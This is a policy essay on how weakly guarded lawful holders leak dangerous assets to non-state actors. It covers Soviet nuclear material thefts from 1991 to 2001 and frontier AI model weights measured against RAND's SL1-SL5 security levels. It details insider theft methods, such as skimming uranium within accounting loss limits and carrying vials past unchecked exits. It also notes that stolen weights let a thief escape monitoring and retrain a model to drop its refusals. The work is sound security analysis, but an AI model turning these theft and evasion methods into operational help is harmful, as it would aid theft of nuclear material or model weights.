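# Weakly guarded states as a route to non-state actors: the former Soviet Union, Pakistan and frontier AI weights

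## What a weak-link holder is and what there is to steal

Security policy analysts have long argued that a terrorist or criminal group that cannot make a dangerous thing itself will get it from whichever lawful owner guards it worst. A weak-link holder is a lawful owner whose security is well below that of the other owners. If a non-state actor (a terrorist group, a criminal group or an individual not acting for a government) obtains the thing from a weak-link holder, that holder has become a conduit, whether or not it meant to.

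The argument developed around nuclear weapons. Before its collapse in 1991, the Soviet Union had more than 27,000 of them and enough weapons-grade plutonium and uranium to triple that number, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Loose Nukes* (2006). Economic distress, crime and corruption followed, and "loose nukes" became the phrase for weapons or material that might go astray. Hansell and Potter, introducing a volume on nuclear terrorism, recall that until September 2001 the concern was generally that "rogue states" would get them, and that few experts thought terrorist groups even aimed at large-scale nuclear violence. After the attacks that month, the fear shifted to terrorists, and Pakistan, a recent nuclear power with many Islamist militants on its own soil, joined Russia as a concern. The same argument is now made about the files that make up the most capable AI models,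 since organisations other than the developer can lawfully hold copies.

### Weapons-usable material

The nuclear fear was mostly about two materials, highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs depend on, and enrichment raises that share. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines HEU as uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. A typical power reactor uses uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90 percent or more. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* notes that all HEU is potentially usable in a weapon, given enough material and expertise. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors create it inside uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant then has to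 separate it from the spent fuel.

Making either substance is the hard part. Enrichment is difficult and expensive because it means separating isotopes with very similar chemical and physical properties. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), it is well beyond the ability of even the most sophisticated terrorist organisation. An enrichment plant is therefore a poor target for a thief, who would have to keep control of it and run it.

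A finished warhead would spare a group all of this work, but states guard most of their warheads heavily. CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, adds that a stolen weapon might have security features that make it inoperable without its arming codes. That protection is uncertain, because outsiders know little about what locks Russian or Pakistani weapons carry. Still, the record up to 2006 also suggests that warheads are harder to steal than material. The Council on Foreign Relations found no confirmed report of a missing Soviet warhead, but eighteen smuggling incidents involving HEU since 1993. More states also hold material than warheads. Robert Litwak (2016), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, counted nine states with nuclear weapons and 26 with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks, down from a Cold War high of 57.

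The usual yardstick for the size of a theft is the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in HEU. That much uranium-235 is found in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, or 125 kilograms enriched to 20 percent. One stolen kilogram at 90 percent holds 0.9 kilograms of uranium-235, or 3.6 percent of a significant quantity.

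The IAEA uses these figures to set how often inspectors must visit. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, explains why it is wrong to read them, as people often do, as the minimum for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA did the same, it would need about twice as many inspections, which its member states would have to pay for. A theft somewhat below the IAEA's figure is therefore still dangerous, though a few grams of HEU are only a sample, too little for a bomb.

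### Ways out of a state's hands

Litwak sorts the terrorist routes into transfer, leakage (his word for theft) and home production from illicitly obtained material, and argues that each depends on a state's act or negligence. Home production starts with obtaining the material, so it is hardly a separate way for material to get out. But "leakage" covers several different events that need different safeguards. The following split is more useful.

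- Deliberate transfer, where a government decides to hand the thing over. The Bush administration feared that Saddam Hussein would acquire a nuclear weapon and pass it to terrorists, and this fear helped drive the invasion of Iraq in 2003.
- Insider theft, where a person with authorised access steals or helps a thief, as when an employee of the Luch institute near Moscow carried out HEU in small amounts in 1992.
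- Outside attack, where people without access get in by force or stealth. In October 2001 a Russian official reported that the authorities had twice in eight months foiled terrorists who were staking out a secret weapons store. That is reconnaissance, a step short of an attack.
- Loss of state control, where a government no longer rules the place in which the thing sits. When the Islamic State took Mosul it gained the university's chemistry department, which Litwak saw as a possible start towards weapons that normally only states can make.
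- The passing of knowledge without material. After 1991 the worry was that poorly paid Soviet nuclear scientists would sell their skills to the highest bidder.

It is easy but misleading to group knowledge with the other things that can be stolen. When a scientist shares what he knows, no material goes missing, and the recipient still has no uranium. Material accounting, the measuring and recording meant to reveal losses, will therefore show none. In the best-known Pakistani scandal, a network run by the scientist A.Q. Khan supplied nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The buyers were governments that wanted the means to make bomb material. The case shows that a well-placed insider could do business abroad, but it is only indirect evidence that a terrorist could get a bomb's worth of HEU out of Pakistan.

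### Why a deliberate hand-over is unlikely

Of these routes, deliberate transfer got the most political attention in 2003. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) argue that such a transfer is unlikely, starting from the leader's motive. A leader who does not care about retaliation can launch the weapon directly. Going through a terrorist group makes sense only for a leader who fears retaliation and expects to stay anonymous, so the danger depends on how likely anonymity is.

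In *The Sham of All Fears*, Lieber and Press (2013) counted conventional terror attacks because there were no nuclear ones to count. Investigators had traced about 40 percent of attacks with up to four deaths to a perpetrator, and 73 percent of those that killed more than a hundred people. For attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major allied country, they had traced 36 of 37, or 97 percent.

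Once the group is identified, the argument for tracing its sponsor relies on the sponsor's caution. A government staking its survival on a terrorist group would pick one it had worked with for years and knew to be competent. Such groups are few and typically have a single sponsor, and in 2013 Pakistan was the only state sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The argument also doesn't depend on matching the isotopes in the debris to a particular reactor. The policy brief version, the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, credits past successes to phone intercepts, informants and tips from allies.

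Thirty-seven incidents is a small sample, and all of them were conventional. Extrapolating from them is probably conservative, though, because a nuclear attack would prompt a far larger investigation, with far fewer possible sources to check. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, accepts most of the argument on these grounds but notes that it assumes the material came from a state rather than an individual such as Khan. A reader of *The Sham of All Fears* raised a related worry about semi-independent security services, whose government could blame a rogue officer afterwards. Press replied that no sane leader would risk the regime on an enemy believing this, which seems right. He conceded that a rogue commander might get a bomb if a regime collapsed, but said this was a different danger from the one they had assessed.

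Litwak still regarded North Korea as the one state that might deliberately sell a weapon or nuclear technology to terrorists, and wanted Washington to threaten to remove the regime if it did. But such a threat can only deter a transfer that the leadership decides on. A guard who sells a key or a technician who steals uranium is not weighing the survival of the state. Levi, writing on deterrence for the Council on Foreign Relations, therefore treats authorised transfers and security breaches as separate problems. Threatening to punish a careless owner might push it to spend more on security, but, as Litwak notes, it might also give that owner less reason to let foreigners in to help.

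So the more convincing Lieber and Press are, the more of the remaining risk lies in leakage. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation drew this conclusion within weeks, calling the hand-over scenario far-fetched to begin with and theft of material the likelier route. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Global Terrorism and Nuclear Proliferation after 9/11* also ranks theft from badly secured sites, mainly Russian ones, above deliberate transfer. The amounts make this plausible. World stocks of HEU stood at roughly 1.39 million kilograms in 2013, and one significant quantity at 90 percent enrichment is about a fifty-thousandth of that. Lieber and Press placed the material for a crude weapon within "the rounding error of the rounding error". If theft is the main fear, the most dangerous owner is the most careless one, which may well be a partner or an ally, rather than the most hostile one,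 like Iraq in 2003.

### Model weights and the RAND scale

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. As with weapons-usable material, the expensive step is finished before there is anything to steal. Training cost an estimated 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Gemini Ultra, but once the weights exist, producing a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) costs less than half a cent. These figures come from Sella Nevo, who led the main study of the subject at the research organisation RAND, in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. The per-token price slightly understates a thief's costs, because just loading a file of several terabytes takes a good deal of specialised hardware. A thief with a private copy also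 escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model to drop its refusals.

The distinction between material and knowledge also applies to AI. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stolen weights with leaked know-how about building models. Know-how can leak from a company in one conversation and may stay useful for several generations of models, but it is worth little to anyone without the computing power, data and engineers to act on it. A terrorist or criminal group will usually be short of all three, so weights look more useful to it because they work immediately.

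RAND (2024) examined how well an organisation would have to guard frontier AI weights. It interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, listed 38 methods of attack, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should withstand. The right-hand column gives RAND's rough measure of each attacker's operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of the operation |
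|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access |
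| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for non-state actors. RAND put syndicates, terrorists and disgruntled employees in one class because stopping any of them takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Nevo illustrated this risk by supposing that fifty employees can read the weights and each has a 98 percent chance of not leaking them. If they act independently, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. The 98 percent is his guess at what a confident chief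 executive might claim, and nobody has measured it, but the result explains why RAND wants so few people to have access.

The scale is rough. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state. The attacker classes also describe a single operation, so a holder that faces many attempts is at more risk than its level suggests. The classes also count human labour at 2024 prices. A tool that lets one hacker do the work of ten would move a small group up a class at no extra cost, and RAND expected the feasibility of some attacks to change substantially.

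RAND did not rate any named developer on the scale. It listed "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate method of attack. A thief who finds a badly guarded copy does not have to defeat the security around the original. RAND proposed that developers gather all copies onto a few closely monitored systems. A developer can do this with the copies it holds, but it does not control a copy that another organisation lawfully keeps. Protecting its own copies at SL3 does little to prevent theft of the model if the other organisation stores it on an SL1 server.

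## How Soviet nuclear controls failed and what was stolen, 1991 to 2001

Before 1991, the Soviet Union kept almost all of its weapons-usable material under very tight security, according to the National Academies' *Importance of Modern MPC&A Systems in Russia* (MPC&A stands for material protection, control and accounting). It relied on controlling people and did little to measure the material itself. Once the state could no longer pay, watch and confine its nuclear workers, sites with the same fences and much the same staff became easy to steal from. The first known thief of bomb-grade uranium began stealing within six months of the Soviet collapse.

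### Control over people

The most sensitive plants and laboratories stood in ten closed cities. The US Embassy in Moscow's *Overview of Nuclear Material Protection, Control and Accounting in Russia* (1994), a cable later declassified by Washington, describes them. Each lay 40 to 150 kilometres from the open city whose name it borrowed (Chelyabinsk-70, for instance) and had between about 45,000 and more than 100,000 inhabitants. A guarded fence surrounded the whole city, including its farms, schools and hospitals, and stopped both residents and outsiders from crossing freely. Embassy staff met people under forty who had never left their city until a few years earlier. If one member of a family got permission to travel, the others had to stay behind. Drivers bringing supplies often had to hand their lorries over at the boundary to drivers who worked only inside.

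The secret police helped run the programme from the start. Lavrenti Beria, head of the NKVD (the forerunner of the KGB), chaired the committee in charge of it, and the CIA's *Cold War Atomic Intel* notes that state security generals took key management posts at institutes and plants. The KGB later kept nuclear workers under surveillance, as it did other citizens. High pay and status also gave the workers good reasons to be loyal. The system's designers worried mostly about outsiders, especially American spies and saboteurs. They gave civilian sites less protection than military ones, and fuel plants less than weapons plants.

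Plants kept handwritten records of the nuclear material that came in and went out, but nobody could turn these into a running total or reconcile them with a physical count. A visiting delegate from Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, told the embassy that his group had surveyed six organisations and concluded that Russia had no nuclear accounting system. Each organisation claimed to have one, but no two were alike. The National Academies heard of a case in which HEU was recorded as low-enriched uranium, and of plants that kept undeclared reserves so that they could always meet their production quotas. Stealing from an undeclared reserve would not create a shortage in the records.

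The United States, like the Soviet Union, kept poor records of its nuclear material. In 1996 the Department of Energy listed 2.8 tonnes of its own plutonium as unaccounted for. Bunn, in *Beyond Crises*, thinks it very likely that waste and overestimated production explain the gap and that nobody stole any of it, but adds that the records were too poor to be sure.

The Soviet case was dangerous because so many other controls depended on the police state. A worker who wanted to sell HEU had to be willing to risk a privileged job, carry the material past the guards, get out of the city, meet a buyer without the KGB noticing and cross a closed border. Any one of these seemingly separate obstacles might stop him, but they all relied on a state with the money and power to manage its citizens' lives, and they weakened together after 1991. Material accounting, the control that depends least on loyal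 workers and closed borders, barely existed in the Soviet Union.

### What happened to it after 1991

Funding failed first, and the Ministry of Atomic Energy (Minatom), which ran most of the nuclear complex, told its institutes to support themselves. Wages lost their value and often arrived months late. Private security firms hired away reliable guards, and managers gave low priority to anything that earned no income, including security.

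People and goods then began to move more freely. By 1994 residents of closed cities still needed a pass to leave, but the authorities reportedly granted passes for travel within Russia routinely, and supply lorries seemed to drive in and out fairly freely. The borders between the newly independent states (NIS) were also weak. *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995* (Ewell, 1998) describes a ring at the Ulba metallurgy plant in Kazakhstan that sent low-enriched uranium and other metals to Russia by passenger bus and ordinary car.

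The guards who stayed provided weak protection. Mytsykov, an aide to Russia's General Prosecutor, described the prosecutor's checks in *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* (1995). At Avangard, a weapons plant in the closed city of Arzamas-16, soldiers tested the checkpoint by having people carry material out, and the sentries let through one in every two or three. Exits had no equipment to detect nuclear material, so guards relied on random searches. At a shipbuilding enterprise in the north, nuclear material was kept on the ground floor of a building with no alarm, no guard and no proper locks. Mytsykov still maintained that Russian plants had a "high enough level" of accounting and protection in general, which is hard to reconcile with his own examples.

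Nobody outside the operating ministries could force improvements. Russia's civilian regulator, Gosatomnadzor, had formal authority to inspect, but PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol Digest №1 1996* (1996) carried a contributor's complaint that the Defence Ministry had blocked the regulator's work for years, despite orders issued in 1992 and 1993, until a presidential order in July 1995. Gosatomnadzor officials told the embassy that their main problem was a lack of money. American specialists who had visited the sites thought the repairs would cost billions of dollars.

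Russian officials took offence at foreign criticism and pointed out that their system had worked almost flawlessly for over forty years. The embassy partly agreed. It attributed some of the new danger to decaying security measures, but more to changes in Russian society and in the kind of threat. This seems right, since the best-documented theft of the decade did not require breaking through a barrier that had once worked. The existing barriers had never been tested against a trusted employee who needed money and was free to travel.

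### Warheads and material

The Soviet Union's 27,000 or more warheads were the bigger fear in 1991, and the military handled them better. It had begun pulling them back before the collapse. It cut the number of storage sites from more than 600 across the Soviet Union in 1989 to about 100 by January 1995, nearly all of them in Russia. The last tactical warheads outside Russia left Ukraine in May 1992. The last strategic warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

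The withdrawal of nuclear weapons was not always orderly. Bunn recounts a case from the researcher Sokov in which a crowd blocked a runway, and troops used cannon fire to dig a trench and scare people off so that they could fly the weapons out before armed gangs arrived. The troops got the weapons out, and the thefts that Bunn regards as real were all of nuclear material rather than weapons.

Warheads were easier to secure than nuclear material. A specialised directorate of the Defence Ministry guarded them, and the military could count them individually and move them by train and aircraft to fewer sites. The material was spread over some forty sites, where the US Department of Energy eventually judged that more than 400 buildings needed better security. Much of the material was oxide, solution or scrap, and taking fifty grams of powder from a large batch would leave no visible gap, unlike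 taking a warhead.

Even the total amount of Soviet weapons material was uncertain. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the US Congress's audit office, put Soviet production at about 1,200 tonnes of HEU and plutonium combined. A few years later, the National Academies used US government figures of 1,200 tonnes of HEU plus 150 tonnes of plutonium in Russia alone, about half of it in weapons. The 150-tonne difference equals thousands of significant quantities, and Russian records could not have resolved it. In 1997 US intelligence stated that the Russians might not know where all their material was. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) estimated that about 650 tonnes was in forms attractive to thieves.

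### The theft at Luch

Leonid Smirnov had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, south of Moscow. Luch developed reactors for spacecraft, and his laboratory handled uranium enriched to 90 percent. He told his story in a 1996 Frontline television interview, which is titled *Yuri Smirnov* although his first name is Leonid.

Smirnov had always lived from one pay packet to the next, but he had been able to plan ahead. In 1992 prices began rising faster than wages every week, and he panicked. Then he read in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium, and he decided to take about the same amount.

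His job made this easy because he both weighed the material and kept the account of it. No plant that processes uranium gets all of it back. Some collects in pipes and ducts or goes out with the waste, so accountants compare the stock at the start and end of a period and accept a certain gap. Camp, in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, calls Luch's limit of 3 percent unusually high. The books show a shortage only when real losses and theft together exceed the limit. Smirnov kept real losses small by working very neatly, and took part of the difference between those losses and the limit. He estimated that he took about 1 percent a month.

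Smirnov took about 1.5 kilograms in all, over three and a half months by his own recollection or five months (May to September 1992) by most accounts. If he took 1 percent of the material he handled each month, he must have handled roughly 30 to 45 kilograms a month, and the 3 percent limit would have covered a monthly loss of about a kilogram. At that rate, a significant quantity of HEU could have gone missing in about two years without exceeding the limit, although some of it would have been real processing losses rather than theft. Camp reads the 1 percent as the share of the facility's whole stock that Smirnov took in total, but Smirnov described it as a monthly rate.

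If a loss limit is set as a percentage, the permitted loss grows with the size of the plant. Mytsykov cited Mayak, a huge complex in the Urals, where normal losses ranged from 0.08 to 0.85 percent. That is a difference of 7.7 kilograms per tonne processed, which would be almost a significant quantity if the tonne were plutonium. Camp notes that the IAEA recommends basing the limit on the amount a weapon would need.

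When his colleagues went out to smoke, Smirnov tipped some powder into a fifty-gram glass vial of the kind the laboratory used for samples. He wiped the vial with a chemical solution, checked it with a Geiger counter, wrapped it in paper and put it in his pocket, and later in his bag. The only detectors were in the locker rooms, for workers to check their own hands, and nobody searched bags. At home he emptied the vial into a jar on his balcony. The next day he took the empty vial back and threw it in with the waste for burning. Hobbs and Moran (2015), in *Insider Threats*, estimate that he did this 25 to 30 times, which fits the 1,538 grams investigators later weighed. He had overshot his target by about 300 grams because he had no scale at home. By then he was anxious and wanted the powder out of his flat.

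He had not given much thought to selling the uranium. He meant to leave it in a luggage locker at a Moscow railway station, walk around the city looking at the nameplates of Russian and foreign firms, and drop hints. He hoped for 500 dollars at most, which was two years' salary and enough to buy a new refrigerator and a gas stove.

On Friday 9 October 1992 Smirnov packed three metal containers in sheets of lead, put them in a wheeled travel bag and went to Podolsk station. On the platform he met some drunk neighbours. The police were looking for them for stealing storage batteries from the factory where they worked, and arrested all four men, including Smirnov. He was afraid that the officers would open the containers and spill the contents, so he told them it was uranium, and they moved as far away as they could in the small room.

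Accounts of the arrest differ slightly. According to the GAO's case summaries, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. No one was looking for uranium in either version, and Frontline's *Podolsk, Russia* confirms that the loss did not show up in the plant's balance books. A court gave Smirnov three years' probation in March 1993, though it could have sent him to prison for ten years.

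If it was enriched to 90 percent, the uranium Smirnov stole contained about 1.4 kilograms of uranium-235, between 5 and 6 percent of a significant quantity. An IAEA analyst later gave the enrichment as 45 percent, which would halve both figures. Smirnov knew he had far too little for a bomb and said that what a buyer did with it would have been the buyer's problem.

Cheap measures would probably have caught him. Camp lists a rule against working alone with HEU, radiation monitors at the exits and bag checks. Yet in 1994, two years after the theft, officials who looked at Luch's first storehouse found unmarked containers and no standard accounting of uranium, even in the last stage of reprocessing.

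### The other thefts

*Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) identifies 18 incidents between 1991 and 2001 as significant. Smirnov's theft is the first, and the table below lists seven more. Some details about the thieves come from Ewell and the GAO's summaries. The third column gives the paper's amounts as a share of the IAEA's significant quantity, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

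| Case | Material | Share of a significant quantity | Source | Thief | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreeva Guba, July 1993 | 1.8 kg HEU, 36% | 2.6% | Naval fuel store | Two sailors, one of them a guard | Security officers found fuel rods missing |
| Sevmorput, November 1993 | 4.5 kg HEU, 20% | 3.6% | Naval shipyard near Murmansk | Three suspects, two of them naval officers; two convictions | A suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a buyer |
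| Elektrostal, May 1994 | 1.7 kg HEU, 21% | 1.4% | Fuel plant near Moscow | A plant employee with two others | Russian police sting, June 1995 |
| Munich, August 1994 | 363 g plutonium | 4.5% | Probably a physics institute at Obninsk | Russian accomplices, with brokers from Colombia and Spain | German police sting |
| Prague, December 1994 | 2.7 kg HEU, 87.7% | 9.5% | Probably Obninsk | A group including a former nuclear institute worker | Anonymous tip about a parked car |
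| Sukhumi, between 1992 and 1997 | About 2 kg HEU, 90% | 7.2% | Vekua Institute, Georgia | Unknown | Inspectors found it missing; never recovered |
| Chelyabinsk region, 1998 (foiled) | 18.5 kg HEU, enrichment unknown | 15% if enriched to 20%; 67% if to 90% | Unnamed nuclear site | A group of employees | Security service reported stopping it |

Andreeva Guba is the only one of the seven cases in which the owner's discovery of a loss led to arrests. The thieves took fuel rods, which are as easy to count as warheads. CISAC's *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, a summary of research by Scott Sagan and Matthew Bunn, finds the same pattern in thefts around the world. Insiders took part in every theft whose circumstances are known, and the remaining cases involved bulk material that nobody had missed, which also points to insiders.

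The insiders included guards as well as scientists. At Andreeva Guba the guard was one of the thieves, and *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* quotes a senior Russian security manager who considered guards "the most dangerous internal adversaries".

Potter and Sokova found that in most of the ten cases from 1992 to 1995 an employee had acted alone, out of serious economic need. Smirnov worked alone, while two or three men worked together in the naval thefts, but the motive hardly varied. Zaitseva and Steinhausler, who kept a database of such incidents, could describe the thieves in six thefts and found that profit was the motive in five. The thieves were amateurish sellers. The Sevmorput group kept its fuel rods in a garage for months while it looked for a buyer, and the Prague group hid its uranium for about six months. Most of the buyers who appeared were police or intelligence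 agents.

The number of cases also makes the leakage look broader than it was. Undercover police in Landshut, Germany, obtained 0.8 grams of HEU from a dealer in June 1994, and PBS reports that it was identical to the uranium found in the parked car in Prague six months later. Czech police found two more small samples from the same batch in 1995, so the four seizures probably go back to one theft. Potter and Sokova trace the Munich plutonium to Obninsk too, along with about 150 grams of HEU that the Lithuanian authorities found in a Vilnius bank vault in 1993. That HEU was embedded in a shipment of beryllium, and the people handling the shipment may not have known it was there.

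Almost all of these sources were civilian institutes, a fuel plant or naval fuel stores, which were less protected than the rest of the system. Six grams of plutonium that German police found by chance in a suspect's home in Tengen may have come from Arzamas-16, but this is unconfirmed. This pattern fits the weak-link argument, since all of these sites belonged to one state and the losses came mainly from those it guarded less well.

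Uranium went missing even from the closed cities. Mytsykov describes a storekeeper at Chelyabinsk-70 who stole 5.5 kilograms of uranium-238, along with platinum, titanium and tantalum, from a store that had never taken an inventory. In Arzamas-16 an unemployed man was found with 5.1 kilograms of uranium-238 from the local weapons institute, and investigators never learned how it had got out. Uranium-238 can't be used as the explosive core of a simple bomb, but both cities were among the best-guarded places in the country. Ewell also reports a Russian criminologist's claim that the authorities knew of several diversions of fissile material from closed cities and had kept them quiet.

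### Disputed cases and totals

The largest completed theft on Potter and Sokova's list, measured by uranium-235, may not have happened as described. In June 1994 Russian news agencies reported that agents had arrested three men in St Petersburg that March for trying to sell about 3 kilograms of 90 percent HEU. The Moscow Times' *Petersburg Arrests 3 for Trying to Sell Uranium* gave the official account, in which a worker named Shevelyov stole 2 kilograms from a fuel plant near Elektrostal in the spring of 1992 and later sent his son to sell it. The GAO adds that about 500 grams of the uranium was in a glass jar in a refrigerator. The case is on the IAEA's list because Russia reported it. But Potter and Sokova found no independent corroboration and no report of a prosecution, and some Russian analysts suspected that officials had invented or altered the case to have something to report.

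Russia did not report the Luch theft to the IAEA, even though the thief had confessed and stood trial. The two naval thefts are also missing from the IAEA's database. Government confirmation is therefore a poor test of whether a case is real. A named defendant and a court sentence are better evidence, and the Luch, Andreeva Guba, Sevmorput, Munich and Prague cases all have both.

What happened at the Vekua Institute in Sukhumi is even less clear. Sukhumi is in Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia in a war that began in 1992. Russian inspectors could not return until 1997, when they found the site abandoned and the HEU from the 1992 inventory gone. In 2001 Valter Kashiya, a senior official at the institute, said that only 655 grams had been involved and that it had reappeared in Poland. A year later he said that 655 grams was only his own laboratory's share, and that the whole institute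 might have had 2 kilograms or more. Georgia never reported a loss, and neither country has acknowledged recovering the material.

Bunn argues that the real nuclear thefts did not happen in the middle of political turmoil. Sukhumi looks like an exception, and it is the only case in the table where the material has never been recovered. For five years, fighting there kept away everyone who might have checked the stock, which poverty alone had not done at Luch or Murmansk.

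Published totals vary widely. For 1993 to 2001, the IAEA's figures add up to 8.73 kilograms, while Potter and Sokova's list comes to over 42. Their total includes 18.5 kilograms at Chelyabinsk that never left the plant. Without Chelyabinsk, St Petersburg and one other uncorroborated case, their list comes to about 16 kilograms, much of it at low enrichment. The uranium in it contains roughly 7.8 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's "significant quantity", and adding the plutonium would not make up the difference. These figures cover only the thefts that came to light.

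### The cases of 1998 to 2001

After mid-1995 the confirmed cases stopped for about three years. Ewell offered two hopeful explanations, Western help with security and greater awareness of the problem, and several gloomier ones, including that thieves might have become more skilful or might still be holding material they had stolen earlier. Thieves had done the latter with a 280-kilogram fuel assembly taken from the Ignalina power plant in Lithuania in 1992. They buried part of it for later, and pieces kept turning up until 1997. The assembly was ordinary reactor fuel, but HEU takes up less space and is just as easy to bury.

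The rouble collapsed in the summer of 1998. The National Academies heard that some guards at nuclear sites had no winter uniforms, were not being paid, and left their posts to look for food. Strikes broke out in Snezhinsk, the closed city formerly called Chelyabinsk-70. That December the regional head of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Valeriy Tretyakov, announced that his officers had stopped employees of a local nuclear facility from stealing 18.5 kilograms of material.

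If this is true, it is the most serious case of the decade. It involved twelve times as much material as Luch, and a group of insiders who could presumably have covered for one another and so defeated a rule against working alone. Some Russian researchers think the local FSB made the story up to impress Moscow, since Tretyakov spoke two days before the secret services' annual holiday and no trial was ever reported. But Viktor Yerastov, who headed nuclear accounting at Minatom, described the case in 1999, and another Minatom official confirmed in 2000 that the material was HEU. The ministry had earlier denied the incident in private, and it had no obvious reason to back an invention that embarrassed it. Something probably did happen, but how close the group came to succeeding is unknown.

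Potter and Sokova saw three changes in these years: insiders working in groups instead of alone, smuggling routes running south towards the Middle East instead of west towards Europe, and more interest from organised crime. The evidence for each is thin. Groups were not really new, because the Ulba ring of the mid-1990s had ended with 18 arrests in Kazakhstan, and the director of a Mayak isotope factory had ordered his staff to falsify customs papers for illegal exports for at least two years. These cases involved low-enriched uranium and medical or industrial isotopes, so they were not included in lists of thefts of weapons-usable material.

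The main evidence for a southern route is a case in Batumi, a Georgian port near the Turkish border, where police arrested four people in April 2000 with 920 grams of HEU enriched to 30 percent. The other example is a vial of a few grams of HEU that a Bulgarian customs officer found in a car in May 1999, after the driver had tried to bribe him. Potter and Sokova cite reports that it was meant for sale in Turkey. According to the GAO, the driver had already failed to sell it in Turkey and was heading north to try Romania. The few grams of HEU that French police seized in July 2001 had gone west, to Paris.

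Zaitseva and Steinhausler found no apparent link to organised crime in any of the 25 cases they rated highly credible. Russian police did arrest six members of a gang near Moscow in December 2001 who were offering more than a kilogram of supposedly weapons-grade uranium, but the material was reactor fuel enriched to 2.4 percent, stolen from Elektrostal years before. The gang either could not tell what it had or was trying to cheat its customers.

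By then, accounting was good enough to reveal discrepancies but not to establish their causes. In October 2001 an official of Gosatomnadzor, the Russian nuclear regulator, told an IAEA meeting that dozens of recent violations included one loss of nuclear material of the "highest consequence". The amount a plant received did not match the sender's shipping document. Someone might have stolen the difference in transit, or stolen it at the sending plant and forged the document, or a clerk might have made a mistake. A year later the regulator's head, Yuri Vishnevsky, said that the losses he could discuss came to grams of weapons-grade material or kilograms of ordinary reactor uranium, though he acknowledged that the quantity was "another question". He said the losses occurred most often at the fuel plants in Elektrostal and Novosibirsk (Digges 2002).

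## Repairing security in the former Soviet states, 1991 to 2026

American help began before anyone had been caught stealing nuclear material. In November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, Harvard researchers published a study of what might happen to its nuclear arsenal, and Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar pushed the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act through Congress. The work that followed, usually called Nunn-Lugar or Cooperative Threat Reduction, lasted more than twenty years in Russia. Some of it removed weapons and material, and some of it improved the guarding of what stayed. Unlike removal, guarding needs money and attention for as long as the weapons or material remain.

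### Nunn-Lugar and Project Sapphire

For the first year, Congress let the Defense Department spend up to 400 million dollars to help the new states move, store and dismantle Soviet weapons. Joshi and Kassenova, in *Cooperative Threat Reduction and Pakistan*, consider the removal of nuclear weapons from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine the programme's most important task. It was unclear at first whether the three governments would give up the weapons, and American aid gave them a reason and the means to do so. The Russian military had withdrawn the tactical warheads by May 1992, probably too early for American money to have made much difference, so the programme deserves more credit for removing the strategic ones.

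Critics in Congress feared that American aid would free Russian money for modernising the nuclear arsenal. Some Russians suspected that the Americans wanted to collect secrets or undermine the arsenal from within. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were easier partners because they had agreed to give up all their nuclear weapons, while Russia meant to keep its own. Russia accepted the aid partly because it was too poor to pay for dismantlement itself. Visa problems and disputes over legal liability then delayed many projects.

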